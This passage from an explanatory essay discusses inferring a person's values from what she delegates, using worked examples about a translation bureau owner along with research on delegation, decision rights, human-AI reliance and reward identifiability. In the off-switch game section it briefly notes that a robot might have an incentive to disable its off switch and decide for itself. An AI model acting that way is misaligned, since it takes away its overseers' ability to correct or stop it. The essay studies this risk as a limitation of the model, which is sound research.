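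If D is the expected utility she gains by delegating, before counting c, the softmax rule gives

P(delegate) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(D − c)])

In the leaflet example, D is 0.7w − 0.4. Suppose β is 10, c is zero and the partner initially considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. Before he sees her choose, he gives a 43% probability to w being above 0.57. This rises to 78% after he sees her delegate once, and to 91% after she delegates a second leaflet of the same kind. As β grows, the softmax rule approaches the strict inequality.

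The partner can also be uncertain about c. If he thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, one delegation raises the probability that w is above 0.57 to 81%. It also raises the probability that she places no value on control from 50% to 59%, because an owner who values control is less likely to delegate the leaflet. The calculation can include her opinion of the specialist in the same way, though each additional unknown leaves more combinations that fit the record.

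An observer's easiest mistake is to misjudge which options the owner had. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who only guesses the options may guess badly and so infer the wrong reward function. If the owner has never heard that the specialist takes hospital work, keeping the leaflet was her only option and is no evidence about w. If she could have delegated with written instructions to hurry, handing the leaflet over without them is further evidence that she cares more about safety.

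That last inference assumes that she compared the available ways of delegating. Jeon and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations where a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When the simulated person chose sensibly, a robot that treated the choice as evidence learned more than one that ignored it. But when the person chose at random, a robot that assumed a sensible choice formed badly distorted beliefs and had high regret. If the person was at least moderately sensible, the robot could misjudge how sensible with little harm to its beliefs. An owner who delegates whatever arrives on a Friday is like the person who chose at random, so the partner would do better to ignore her sorting on Fridays.

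### When delegation is rational

So far we have assumed that the partner knows what the owner expects from the specialist. In practice the partner is uncertain about that too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a principal should delegate if she is unsure of the delegate's accuracy, values and reach (the options and problems the delegate can access). It assumes that both parties maximise expected utility.

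A principal may be willing to delegate any decision. If she and the delegate share a utility function and face the same problems, this is rational only if she totally trusts the delegate. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. If their utility functions may differ, the condition is stricter. On learning the delegate's beliefs and utilities, she would have to agree with the delegate's preferences between actions.

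An observer can use this result to reason backwards from delegation to preferences. If the owner would delegate every possible decision to a specialist whose beliefs and preferences the partner knows, the partner can infer her preferences from the specialist's. But he can never observe that she would delegate every decision, because he sees only the ones that come up. The theorem also requires a rich set of possible actions and a delegate who is certain of his own beliefs and utilities.

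Willingness to delegate one type of decision implies much less agreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal will be offered a bet, at an unknown price, that pays 1 if it rains. She thinks rain has a 50% chance. The delegate will put it at either 60% or 40%, and she is convinced that he is underconfident, so that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. Delegating never does worse than deciding alone, and at a price of 0.5 it raises her expected gain from 0 to 0.25. She therefore delegates every bet on rain, even though she disagrees with him about some of them. For example, if the price is 0.9 and he says 60%, he refuses a bet that she would accept if she knew his forecast.

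Another of the paper's examples can be used to calculate how little a delegation may show about shared values. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob sees one of the two values that are not in the box, which improves his forecast. But whenever he opens the box, he also gains 4 or loses 3. The two are equally likely, and Alice doesn't know which applies.

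If Bob is eager, he always opens the box, so his information is wasted and Alice gets 2 on average. If he is reluctant, he opens it only when he has seen the −5, and she gets 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets alone, and she should keep the decision. (The paper's own total for Bob leaves out two of his correct decisions and so makes him look much worse.)

Suppose an observer sees Alice delegate. A Bob who shared her values would be worth 2.33 to her. If she gives a probability of q to his being misaligned in the way described, delegating is worth 2.33 − 0.42q, which is more than 2 as long as q is below 80%. She could therefore delegate even if she thought there was a 75% chance that Bob's interests differed from hers. The observer can infer that she thinks the value of Bob's information outweighs the harm he may do. For this inference, the observer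 should use expected payoffs instead of the paper's net score, which penalises missed gains separately. In one example, paying Bob a $50 fee gets the better net score, although Alice would then lose money on average and could get zero by never opening the box.

Delegation can be rational when the delegate has access to more options, even if the delegate is no better at deciding. In a third example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but she can access only three boxes, while he can access those three and two better ones. If each is equally likely to face any box they can access, her decisions are worth 0.67 on average and his are worth 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if he charged 1.2. At the bureau, the owner may give a tender to an agency because it knows buyers she has never met. The partner can't conclude from her choice that the owner trusts the agency's judgement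 or shares its priorities.

The partner can use this account to reason backwards from the owner's choice to delegate. He starts with a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a utility function, a value of c, and an opinion of the delegate's accuracy, values and reach. He computes the probability of delegation under each hypothesis and updates by Bayes' rule, much as Kosoy's agent does. The owner may never have put her opinion of the delegate into words, and asking her about it could save him many observations.

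### Choosing a delegate who disagrees

Even a perfectly rational owner with a choice of delegates may not pick the one most like herself, so the partner could be wrong to assume that she has. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a model in which the delegate starts with no special knowledge and decides how much effort to put into learning more. The principal benefits from this effort but doesn't bear its cost.

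Suppose a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. Everyone gets a payoff of 1 if the minister picks the right policy and 0 otherwise. The president is 80% sure that R is right. The minister can discover the truth by investigating, but this reduces his own payoff by 0.3. A minister who is also 80% sure of R expects 0.8 from choosing it immediately and 0.7 from investigating, so he chooses immediately. A minister who is only 60% sure expects 0.6 from choosing immediately, so he investigates and always picks the right policy. The president therefore expects 0.8 from the minister who agrees with her and 1 from the one who is less sure.

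In this simple version, the minister either learns the truth or learns nothing, and the president can do no better than appoint someone who is completely undecided. In the full model, the delegate chooses how much to find out and about which possibility. His starting opinion then also biases his final decision, so the best delegate leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues find that a difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. The principal should choose the same delegate even if she keeps the final decision and only asks for a recommendation.

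An observer who expected the president to appoint a like-minded minister would conclude that she was 60% sure of R. The same could happen at the bureau. An owner who is strongly inclined to refuse refunds might pass refund requests to a colleague who is torn about them, because he will read the file. Her choice would make her look more generous than she is. If the partner knows that she picked the colleague for his diligence, the partner can still infer which way she leans, and that she probably leans further than the colleague.

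### What control itself is worth

The term c would be a problem even if it were rare, and experiments suggest that it is common. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures it in the laboratory. In the first part of the experiment, a principal chooses between keeping a decision and delegating it, which reveals how good delegation has to be before she will accept it. In the second part, she puts a price on the gambles that the two options amounted to, with no decision right attached. If she values the delegation gamble more than the other, the difference is what she was willing to give up for control. Most subjects valued decision rights for their own sake.

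The second part is needed because risk aversion can look like a preference for control. Suppose the owner is indifferent between deciding herself, which pays $50 for certain, and delegating, which pays $120 or nothing with equal probability. Delegating pays $60 on average, so control appears to be worth $10 to her. But if she would sell a ticket to the same lottery for $50, she dislikes the risk and places no value on control. If she would sell it for no less than $56, control is worth $6. An observer who sees only her sorting can't make this comparison, so he may mistake risk aversion for a preference for control.

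*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* extends the two-part design with experiments in France and Japan that separate three possible motives. People may dislike being affected by someone else's decision, they may enjoy deciding for others or affecting what others earn, or they may want to carry out their own choice. The motive matters when applying a measured c to a new setting. An owner who enjoys deciding for others has less reason to keep a task that affects only herself, and an owner who dislikes depending on other people may feel differently about depending on software.

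The same problem arises when the principal is a committee. A later experiment with 210 participants used the same method and found that, in aggregate, teams valued decision rights as much as individuals did.

The partner can still draw useful conclusions if he can put limits on c. Suppose he is confident that c lies between 0 and 0.1 in the leaflet example. If the owner delegates, he can conclude that w is above 0.57. If she keeps the leaflet, he can conclude only that w is below 0.71. Delegation is therefore more informative when people value control. When an owner is short of time, c may be negative, and keeping the work is then more informative because she would do it herself only if she cared a good deal about speed.

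### Handing decisions to AI systems

People often delegate whole categories of decisions to software because they can't tell in advance which cases it will handle well. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this with a human and a machine that each see some features of a case and miss others. Cases that look the same to the human form a category, and she delegates the category if the machine's average loss over those cases is lower than hers. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the correct one. She doesn't review the machine's choices.

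Suppose eight out of ten letters from old clients deserve a $50 refund, and the other two are fraudulent and deserve nothing. The owner recognises old clients but can't detect fraud, so the best she can do is pay them $40 every time, with an average squared loss of 400. The assistant can detect fraud but doesn't know who is an old client. It pays nothing on the fraudulent letters and $35 on the rest, which brings the average squared loss down to 180. She therefore hands over every letter from old clients, although on eight out of ten her $40 would have been closer to the correct refund than the assistant's $35.

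If the partner has the complete files, he may treat each letter as a separate choice. He would then see her repeatedly prefer $35 to $40 for honest old clients and conclude that she wants to pay them less. To avoid this, he has to calculate the inequality over all the letters she couldn't tell apart, using only what she knew when she sorted them.

The machine's designer also affects what a principal delegates. Greenwood and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that people use for personal trips but never for business travel. Its designer therefore re-optimises it only for personal trips, perhaps making it worse at business ones. Users may then delegate more personal bookings and fewer business ones, although their preferences haven't changed. An observer who compares records from before and after such an update needs to account for the change in the machine. The same caution applies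 to Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code approve more of its actions automatically, since they may trust the agent more without caring less about the outcome.

The model gives a rule for how a well-informed user ought to delegate, and Greenwood and colleagues study it with proofs and simulations instead of human subjects. They also show how to extend it to users who value control or distrust algorithms. To apply it to real users, a designer needs to measure how strong these tendencies are in them.

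### When a person decides not to intervene

A principal can also delegate by doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that has a particular action in mind but doesn't know its value U to the human it serves. U can be negative. The robot has three options:

1. Act immediately, which gives the human U.
2. Switch itself off, which gives her 0.
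3. Tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for U.

The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for her. If she is rational and knows U, she switches it off exactly when U is negative, so her decision not to intervene shows that the action is good for her. The robot is now both the delegate and the observer. Its inference is simpler than the business partner's, because she knows which action she is allowing and doesn't have to guess what a delegate might do.

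Suppose the robot thinks U has a 70% chance of being 1 and a 30% chance of being −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.7, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

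If the human makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting immediately. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 − e in this example, so the robot should wait only if e is below 30%. Mistakes also make her choice weaker evidence. If e is 10% and she lets the robot proceed, the probability that the action is good rises from 70% to 95%. If e is 50%, her choice is random and the probability stays at 70%.

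The general noisy version uses the same softmax rule as the leaflet example, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)) that she lets the action proceed. (The paper's own β measures noise and is the reciprocal of this one.) If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

σ² × (average rate at which the probability of letting it proceed rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules its best guess)

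The first term is the value of what the human knows, and the second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. A robot that is nearly certain gains little from waiting for the human, and may do worse by waiting if she is unreliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A designer could make the robot always defer by making it extremely uncertain, but it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose.

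The game also assumes that the human is paying attention. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the owner has read the assistant's proposal, and that the assistant goes ahead if she hasn't. With the same numbers and an e of 10%, her silence raises the probability that the action is good from 70% to only 80%, compared with 95% if she had certainly read the proposal. An objection lowers the probability to 21% in both cases, because she can object only if she has read the proposal. An assistant that counts every unopened message as approval will become steadily more confident without learning anything, so its designer should have it record whether she saw the proposal.

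Even an attentive owner may say nothing for reasons unrelated to the action. If objecting takes effort, she will let slightly harmful actions pass. If she likes to be in control, she may block slightly useful ones. Both effects move the threshold away from zero, as c does in the leaflet example. The game also leaves out other ways the robot might learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with such alternatives might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and decide for itself.

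## Delegation that depends on past dealings

A principal may delegate a task today and keep a similar one tomorrow, even though her values haven't changed. The bureau's owner might stop sending leaflets to the specialist because she has learned that he makes errors, because he refused her a favour, or because her own translating has improved.

An observer who treats each choice as independent will read all of these as preferences. Suppose the business partner applies the earlier softmax rule to a record of ten leaflets delegated and ten kept. His best estimate of w, the weight she gives to safety, is 0.57, the value at which she would be indifferent between delegating and keeping a leaflet. He gets the same estimate whether she switched between the two at random or delegated the first ten and then stopped for a good reason.

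### When the principal is still learning about the delegate

Herrmann and colleagues outline the "Delegation Bandit", a repeated version of the one-off delegation choice. In each round, the principal decides whether to delegate based on her earlier choices and their results. She then receives a payoff that depends on her choice and on a randomly drawn state of the world. She never sees what payoff the other option would have given her.

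A few poor early results can permanently end delegation, even when delegating suits the principal's values. Suppose w is 0.8 and the probabilities in the earlier leaflet example are correct, so the specialist's leaflets are safe 90% of the time. Delegating is then worth 0.80 to her and keeping the work is worth 0.64. She knows everything except how often the specialist's leaflets are safe. She starts as if she had already seen ten of them, eight of them safe, and updates her estimate by adding each new leaflet she sees to the count. Delegating looks better to her as long as her estimate is above 70%.

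| What has happened | Her estimate of his safety | Next leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8/10 = 0.80 | delegate |
| First leaflet safe | 9/11 = 0.82 | delegate |
| Second leaflet contains a harmful error | 9/12 = 0.75 | delegate |
| Third leaflet contains a harmful error | 9/13 = 0.69 | keep |

After that she gets no more evidence about him, so her estimate stays at 0.69 and she loses 0.16 on every later leaflet. The chance of at least two errors in the first three leaflets is 2.8%, and the chance that she gives up on him at some point is about 4%. If her initial opinion were only as firm as one based on five leaflets, four of them safe, an error in his first leaflet would make her give up, and the chance of giving up at some point would be about 14%.

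*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) calls this kind of chooser "greedy" because she always takes whichever option currently looks best. It reports that in bandit problems, such a chooser typically has some chance of getting stuck on a worse option. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on that chance for a range of short-sighted rules.

A principal can avoid getting stuck by sometimes testing an option she is unsure about. In preliminary simulations, Herrmann and colleagues used a standard rule for this, Upper Confidence Bound, which favours options whose value is still uncertain. The principal's choices converged towards the best delegation policy. But an observer then has to consider that the principal may delegate a leaflet only to find out how good the specialist is. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error becomes less useful as the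 stakes rise, so an observer should expect less of it in decisions where a single mistake is very harmful.

If the partner ignores the owner's learning and assumes that she always rates the specialist's safety at 0.9, her choices contradict each other, because the first three imply that w is above 0.57 and all the later ones imply that it is below 0.57. If he instead knows her initial opinion and sees the same results she does, he can work out her estimate at each choice. She delegated when her estimate was 0.75, so w must be above 0.73, and she stopped when it was 0.69, so w must be below 0.81. He can narrow w to this range only because her opinion changed.

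People don't update their trust exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that a few visible errors by an algorithm can reduce people's trust by more than the rule justifies. But *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites a finding that people change their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system only cautiously from one task to the next, which suggests that early experiences have a disproportionate effect on later delegation. An observer who assumes perfect updating could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a person's trust has changed.

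Delegation can also increase over time without a matching change in trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that participants chose a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task, enough to more than triple over six tasks. Trust showed no matching trend. The participants may have learned the task, grown comfortable with the system or become tired, but the experiment can't show which. The result is also exploratory, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 45%.

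### Returning and withholding favours

Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, use a small game to show how reciprocity can affect behaviour. It has two players, A and B, and two steps:

1. A can help B. This costs A 0.1 and gives B 1.
2. A coin toss decides whether B earns 10 or nothing. Whatever the result, B can also give A 9 at no cost to itself.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In one equilibrium, B gives A the 9 only if A helped in the first step. A therefore helps and ends up with 8.9, while B gets 1 plus an average of 5 from the coin toss, or 6 in total. This equilibrium requires B's policy to depend on the history. If B can respond only to the current state, which is the result of the coin toss, there is an equilibrium in which neither player helps the other, so A gets 0 and B gets an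 average of 5.

The comparison overstates history's value to A because there are other equilibria. Lu and colleagues list the payoffs of every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise.

| A's payoff | B's payoff | Possible if policies depend only on the current state? | Possible if policies depend on history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 4.5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 5 | yes | yes |
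| 4.4 | 6 | no | yes |
| 8.9 | 6 | no | yes |

A can get 9 without any reciprocity. B loses nothing by giving, so it may as well always give, and then A has no reason to help. History lets B make its gift conditional on A's help, which gets B the extra 1.

The arrangement is also fragile. If giving reduced B's payoff by even 0.01, B would refuse in the second step whatever A had done. A would foresee this and not help. When favours reduce the giver's payoff, the players will keep doing them only if they expect further dealings or have some other reason to repay each other.

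Lu and colleagues design delegation among AI agents and do not infer anyone's values, but their game is useful for seeing what an observer could get wrong. Suppose A is a freelancer who takes on an urgent job for B, the bureau's owner, and she later gives him a valuable contract. Her partner, watching this, might conclude that she cares about the freelancer's income, although her payoff doesn't include it. If the freelancer then refuses a job and she gives the next contract to someone else, it will look as if her values have changed.

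A longer record may not correct the mistake. In the equilibrium that pays 8.9 and 6, the freelancer always helps and the owner always gives, so the partner never sees her withhold a contract and her behaviour looks like unconditional generosity. The freelancer's behaviour is the better clue, because he would have no reason to give up 0.1 if he expected the contract anyway.

### When delegation changes the principal's skill

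Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill and reliance on an AI system change together. Let s be her skill, a the AI system's skill and d the share of tasks she delegates, all between 0 and 1. With the paper's default settings, the rates of change are

- skill: s(1 − s) · [(1 − d)(1 − s) − 2ds]
- reliance: 3d(1 − d) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

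In the first line, she gains skill from the tasks she does herself and loses it when she delegates. In the second, (1 − s)² is the expected loss from her work and (1 − a)² is the expected loss from the AI system's. She delegates more when the system's work is better than hers and less when it is worse.

If d were fixed, skill would settle at (1 − d)/(1 + d), so small differences in d would lead to small differences in skill. Someone who always delegates 30% of her tasks would settle at 0.54, and someone who always delegates 36% would settle at 0.47. But when reliance responds to results, nearly everyone ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. A curve through the possible combinations of skill and reliance separates the people who reach one outcome from those who reach the other.

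Suppose two owners start with a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI system's. At that skill, the dividing curve lies at a reliance of one third. The owner who begins by delegating 30% of her letters practises enough to improve, so she delegates less, practises more, and eventually does everything herself. The owner who begins at 36% slowly gets worse, so the system looks better by comparison and she ends up delegating everything. If the system's skill were 0.8, the curve would lie at 0.11 or lower for an owner with a skill of 0.5, so both owners would end up delegating everything.

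A person's good early results with an AI system don't show how well she will perform later. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI system will eventually perform worse than she would have without it, even if it helps her at first. This gap disappears in the long run if she ends up with full skill.

In this model, both owners want the same thing, good work. A partner who looked at their later records and assumed their skill had never changed would conclude that they want different things. To avoid this, he has to update what each owner can expect from doing the work herself. Huang and Vishnoi suggest estimating skill from the tasks she does alone or from randomly chosen test tasks. Random test tasks are safer, because an owner who keeps only the easy letters will look more skilled than she is.

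Huang and Vishnoi present their simplified equations as a guide to the general pattern, not as a model fitted to real users. The two outcomes persist in several variants, including ones with noisy feedback, more than one skill, or a person who learns by studying the AI system's output. But in the main model, reliance depends only on current performance. An owner who looked further ahead might answer some letters herself to stay in practice, even if the system would answer them better. The partner could then mistake her wish to maintain her skill for a preference about those letters.

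### Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves how much an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning, if the observer sees her actions but not her rewards. The amount depends on how she learns.

A no-regret learner is someone whose regret against the best fixed action grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An observer can simply assume that her last action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who does this loses at most 1 more in total than she does. If she loses 100 over 10,000 rounds, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per round. When there are several states, the observer remembers her last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

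But the observer can't recover the rest of her reward function. Suppose an owner always sends leaflets to the same specialist. She has no regret whether she values only his work or values everyone's work equally. No method can distinguish these cases from her choices, so in at least one of them the observer's error never shrinks, however long the record is.

Even the conclusion about the best action requires the owner to be a no-regret learner. The owner who gave up on the specialist after two errors is not one, because she loses 0.16 on every leaflet she keeps. An observer using the rule would wrongly conclude that keeping the leaflets is best for her. His losses would still be close to hers, which grow without limit.

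The observer can recover more from someone who converges to softmax behaviour, because she goes on choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. He records how often she has taken each action and works out which rewards would produce those frequencies. Suppose β is 10, and over a long period she sends 88% of her leaflets to one specialist and 12% to another. The rewards then differ by ln(0.88/0.12)/10, or about 0.20. Her early choices reflect mistaken estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the total error in her estimates grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's total error grows slightly faster, but his average error still goes to zero.

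He needs to know β for this, and he has to fix the sum of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change her behavior. Every action must have occurred at least once, and the bound on his error becomes weak when some actions are very rare. The paper also doesn't establish whether its results extend cleanly to random rewards, which matters for delegation because even a good specialist sometimes makes errors.

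A person who is still learning can even reveal more about her preferences than one who has finished. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two actions, each of which produces an apple half the time and a banana half the time. An expert knows that her choice makes no difference, so it reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers. A beginner who likes apples will tend to repeat an action that has just given her one, which reveals her preference.

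Giles and Chan also simulated people moving around a 5 × 5 grid, with 25 equally likely reward functions. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an observer who wrongly assumed that her behaviour was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. An observer who knew that she was learning but had one parameter of her learning rule wrong usually did much better, often giving it at least 20%. When people's choices contained little noise, however, someone with fixed behaviour revealed more than a learner. Giles and Chan tested only simulated people, but their results support the common practice of giving participants a trial period before recording their choices, if the observer will treat their behaviour as fixed.

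### Keeping the whole history or a summary

An observer can model the principal's choice as depending on the whole history, as Kosoy does with the advisor's policy, or on a few numbers that summarise it. The whole history is different on every occasion. A summary makes occasions comparable but omits some of what happened.

Trust is a common summary of past dealings. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) represents a person's trust in a robot by two running totals, one for positive experience and one for negative, much like the owner's count of safe and unsafe leaflets. It fits the starting totals and the size of each update separately for each participant. Such totals don't record the order of events. A good year followed by a bad week leaves the same totals as a bad week followed by a good year, although many people would trust the second delegate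 more.

A trust score also doesn't determine what someone does when her trust is low. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) contrasts a person who ignores a robot's advice and follows her own judgement with one who does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Suppose each accepts the advice 30% of the time, and the first person still chooses the recommended action 90% of the time when she ignores the advice. She then takes that action 93% of the time overall, while the second person takes it 30% of the time.

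An observer can take a person's trust into account when inferring her values. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a robot learns how a person weighs her health against time by updating its beliefs whenever she accepts or rejects a recommendation. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) assumes that a person accepts a recommendation with a probability that depends on her trust, and otherwise tends to choose the better option under her own reward function.

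Under that assumption, acceptance is weak evidence when trust is high. Suppose she accepts automatically with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise she chooses for herself, and takes the recommended action 90% of the time under one set of values and 10% under another. Overall, she takes it 99% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second, so seeing her take it shifts the odds toward the first set of values by a factor of only 1.09. If she does something else, the odds shift toward the second set by a factor of nine.

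Skill is a useful summary when practice matters, but it can become impossible to measure. An owner who has delegated everything for a year has no recent work of her own to judge. A single score is also the same for every kind of letter, so the partner may need separate scores for refunds and legal complaints.

For favours, the summary of past dealings can be a balance. Lu and colleagues give two learning agents an internal currency that is separate from their rewards. The agents take turns over 20 steps, and on its turn each can give up 1 point of reward to give the other 100. Without the currency, they learn never to help, and both earn nothing. With it, each starts with one unit and can pay that unit for the other's help. They learn to help on every turn, and each earns 990. An agent that accepts payment has to help, so this isn't evidence of voluntary gratitude. The balance also leaves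 out much of the agents' history. After each has helped once, both hold one unit again, the same as when they started.

An observer can test a summary of past dealings by checking whether older events still help to predict the principal's choices once the summary is known. Suppose the owner trusts two specialists equally and is equally skilled in their fields, but delegates less to the one who refused her an urgent job last spring. A summary of only trust and skill then omits something that affects her choices, and the partner should add a balance of favours before drawing conclusions about her values.

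## Checking whether the utility function has been identified

The convergence theorem proves only that the agent acts well for the advisor, which it can do without knowing what she wants. Suppose two hypotheses share an environment and an advisor policy but have different reward functions, and the advisor is β-rational under both. Every observation then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so delegation never changes the odds between them. But her most likely action is optimal under both reward functions, so the agent can take it and lose nothing without knowing which hypothesis is true.

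Suppose the bureau's owner refunds 90% of letters of a certain kind and refuses 10%, and β is 100. Her behaviour is β-rational under any reward function for which refusing loses at most 0.022 of value. She may care a fair amount about refunds or not at all, but the agent should refund in every case.

The difference would matter if the bank introduced a charge that made each refund worth 0.01 less. The agent should then keep refunding if refusing used to lose 0.02, but stop if refusing used to lose 0.001. An agent that still has its advisor can find out which is true by delegating again, but a designer who has copied the learned reward function into a system without an advisor can't.

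### Value learning or cleaned-up imitation

Kosoy describes the method as imitation plus denoising, which fits the theorem well because an agent that copies the advisor's most likely action already has the best possible policy. The revised treatment of corruption uses only the advisor's probabilities, so a designer could delete every reward function from the list of hypotheses without changing the agent's behavior.

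Reward functions help the agent apply what it has learned to new cases. From a few refund letters, the agent might infer that the owner values old clients and predict that she will also put their work first in a busy week. A table of past replies to refund requests doesn't support that prediction. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy. They add that researchers often prefer to learn rewards when an agent has to outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable.

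The theorem's guarantee is about imitation, even if reward functions are a good way to organise the learning. Kosoy's agent can beat its advisor only by avoiding her less frequent mistakes. A chess pupil who understands that his teacher is trying to give checkmate may also find moves that she would usually miss, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent can do this.

Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that inferred rewards need to match a person's real intentions if the goal is to understand her, but not if it is only to imitate her. Imitation is enough for the owner who just wants her letters answered.

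### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the observer knows exactly how the owner makes choices, her behaviour is consistent with several reward functions. If she chooses by softmax, how often she takes each action shows how much the actions differ in value, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that these frequencies never reveal the values themselves.

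Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as long as the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, states this condition. Suppose an assistant can prolong a correspondence in which each message has a reward of −0.1 because it takes time. If the observer's inferred rewards are all 0.2 too high, each message appears to be worth +0.1, and the assistant has a reason to keep the correspondence going. Pitis notes that rescaling the rewards and β together is harmless.

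Potential-based shaping is harder to notice. Choose any number Φ for each state. If γ is the discount factor, the shaped reward is

new reward = old reward + Φ(current state) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

These additions cancel over time because the agent gets back, after discounting, whatever it gave up on entering a state. Only the Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions cannot change it.

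Suppose a client is either happy or upset. A refund makes him happy in the next round, a refusal makes him upset, and γ is 0.9. The table shows two reward functions the owner might have.

| Client's mood and owner's action | Goodwill reward | Refund reward |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, refund | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Happy, refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Upset, refund | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Upset, refuse | 0 | 0 |

With the goodwill reward, the owner gets 1 in each round that the client is happy and loses 0.4 whenever she pays. With the refund reward, she enjoys paying refunds and doesn't care about his mood. Setting Φ to −1 for a happy client and 0 for an upset one turns the goodwill reward into the refund reward. Refusing once and then returning to refunds loses exactly 0.5 in both moods and under both reward functions. A softmax owner would therefore refuse equally often under either reward function, so no number of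 letters would show which one she has.

Kang presents a theorem that softmax behaviour leaves only this ambiguity if the observer knows the environment, the discount and β. Skalse shows that the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the remaining reward functions all rank all policies in the same order. Watching someone who always acts optimally reveals less, since it generally shows only which policies are best, not how she ranks the others.

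The two rewards can lead to different optimal actions when the environment changes. Suppose the bureau opens a complaints desk that keeps clients happy even after a refusal. An owner with the goodwill reward should now refuse, which is worth 10 in total if the client starts out happy, compared with 6 for refunding every time. An owner with the refund reward should keep refunding, for a total of 5 instead of 0. The optimal actions also differ if the owner becomes much less patient. When γ falls below 0.4, only an owner with the refund reward should still refund.

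Skalse proves that this problem is general. If an action leads to different results in the new environment, the original behaviour does not constrain the action's expected reward there.

Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Kang describes a well-known study of bus engines in which the model specifies in advance the payoff of replacing the engine. The same method would give a unique answer for the bureau. But if the observer sets the reward for refusing to zero in both moods, he gets the refund reward even if the owner cares about goodwill. Choosing zero doesn't change his predictions about her in the old environment, but it leads to the wrong advice once the complaints desk opens.

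Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the split between reward and potential instead of fixing it. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and builds the shaping formula into the classifier's score. According to Kang, the method recovers a reward only if the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic results, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum. The bureau fails the first condition because the goodwill reward includes the cost of paying a refund, which depends on the action taken.

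The utility function is harder to identify when the observer also doesn't know the owner's discount or her beliefs about the environment. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a problem with two states and two actions has 11 unknown numbers, while the owner's behaviour supplies only two. The paper notes that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is known. The partner could therefore ask the owner to make some bets for money, to learn her beliefs before he tries to interpret her letters.

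### Separating goals from errors

So far, the observer has known how the owner turns her goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what he can learn if he doesn't. They call this process a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. A planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and bad habits.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove this. If the owner usually pays refunds, for example, all of these explanations fit:

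- She values her old clients and plans fairly well.
- She wants nothing at all and pays refunds out of habit.
- She wants to do whatever she happens to do, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to lose her old clients and is perfectly wrong about how to do it.

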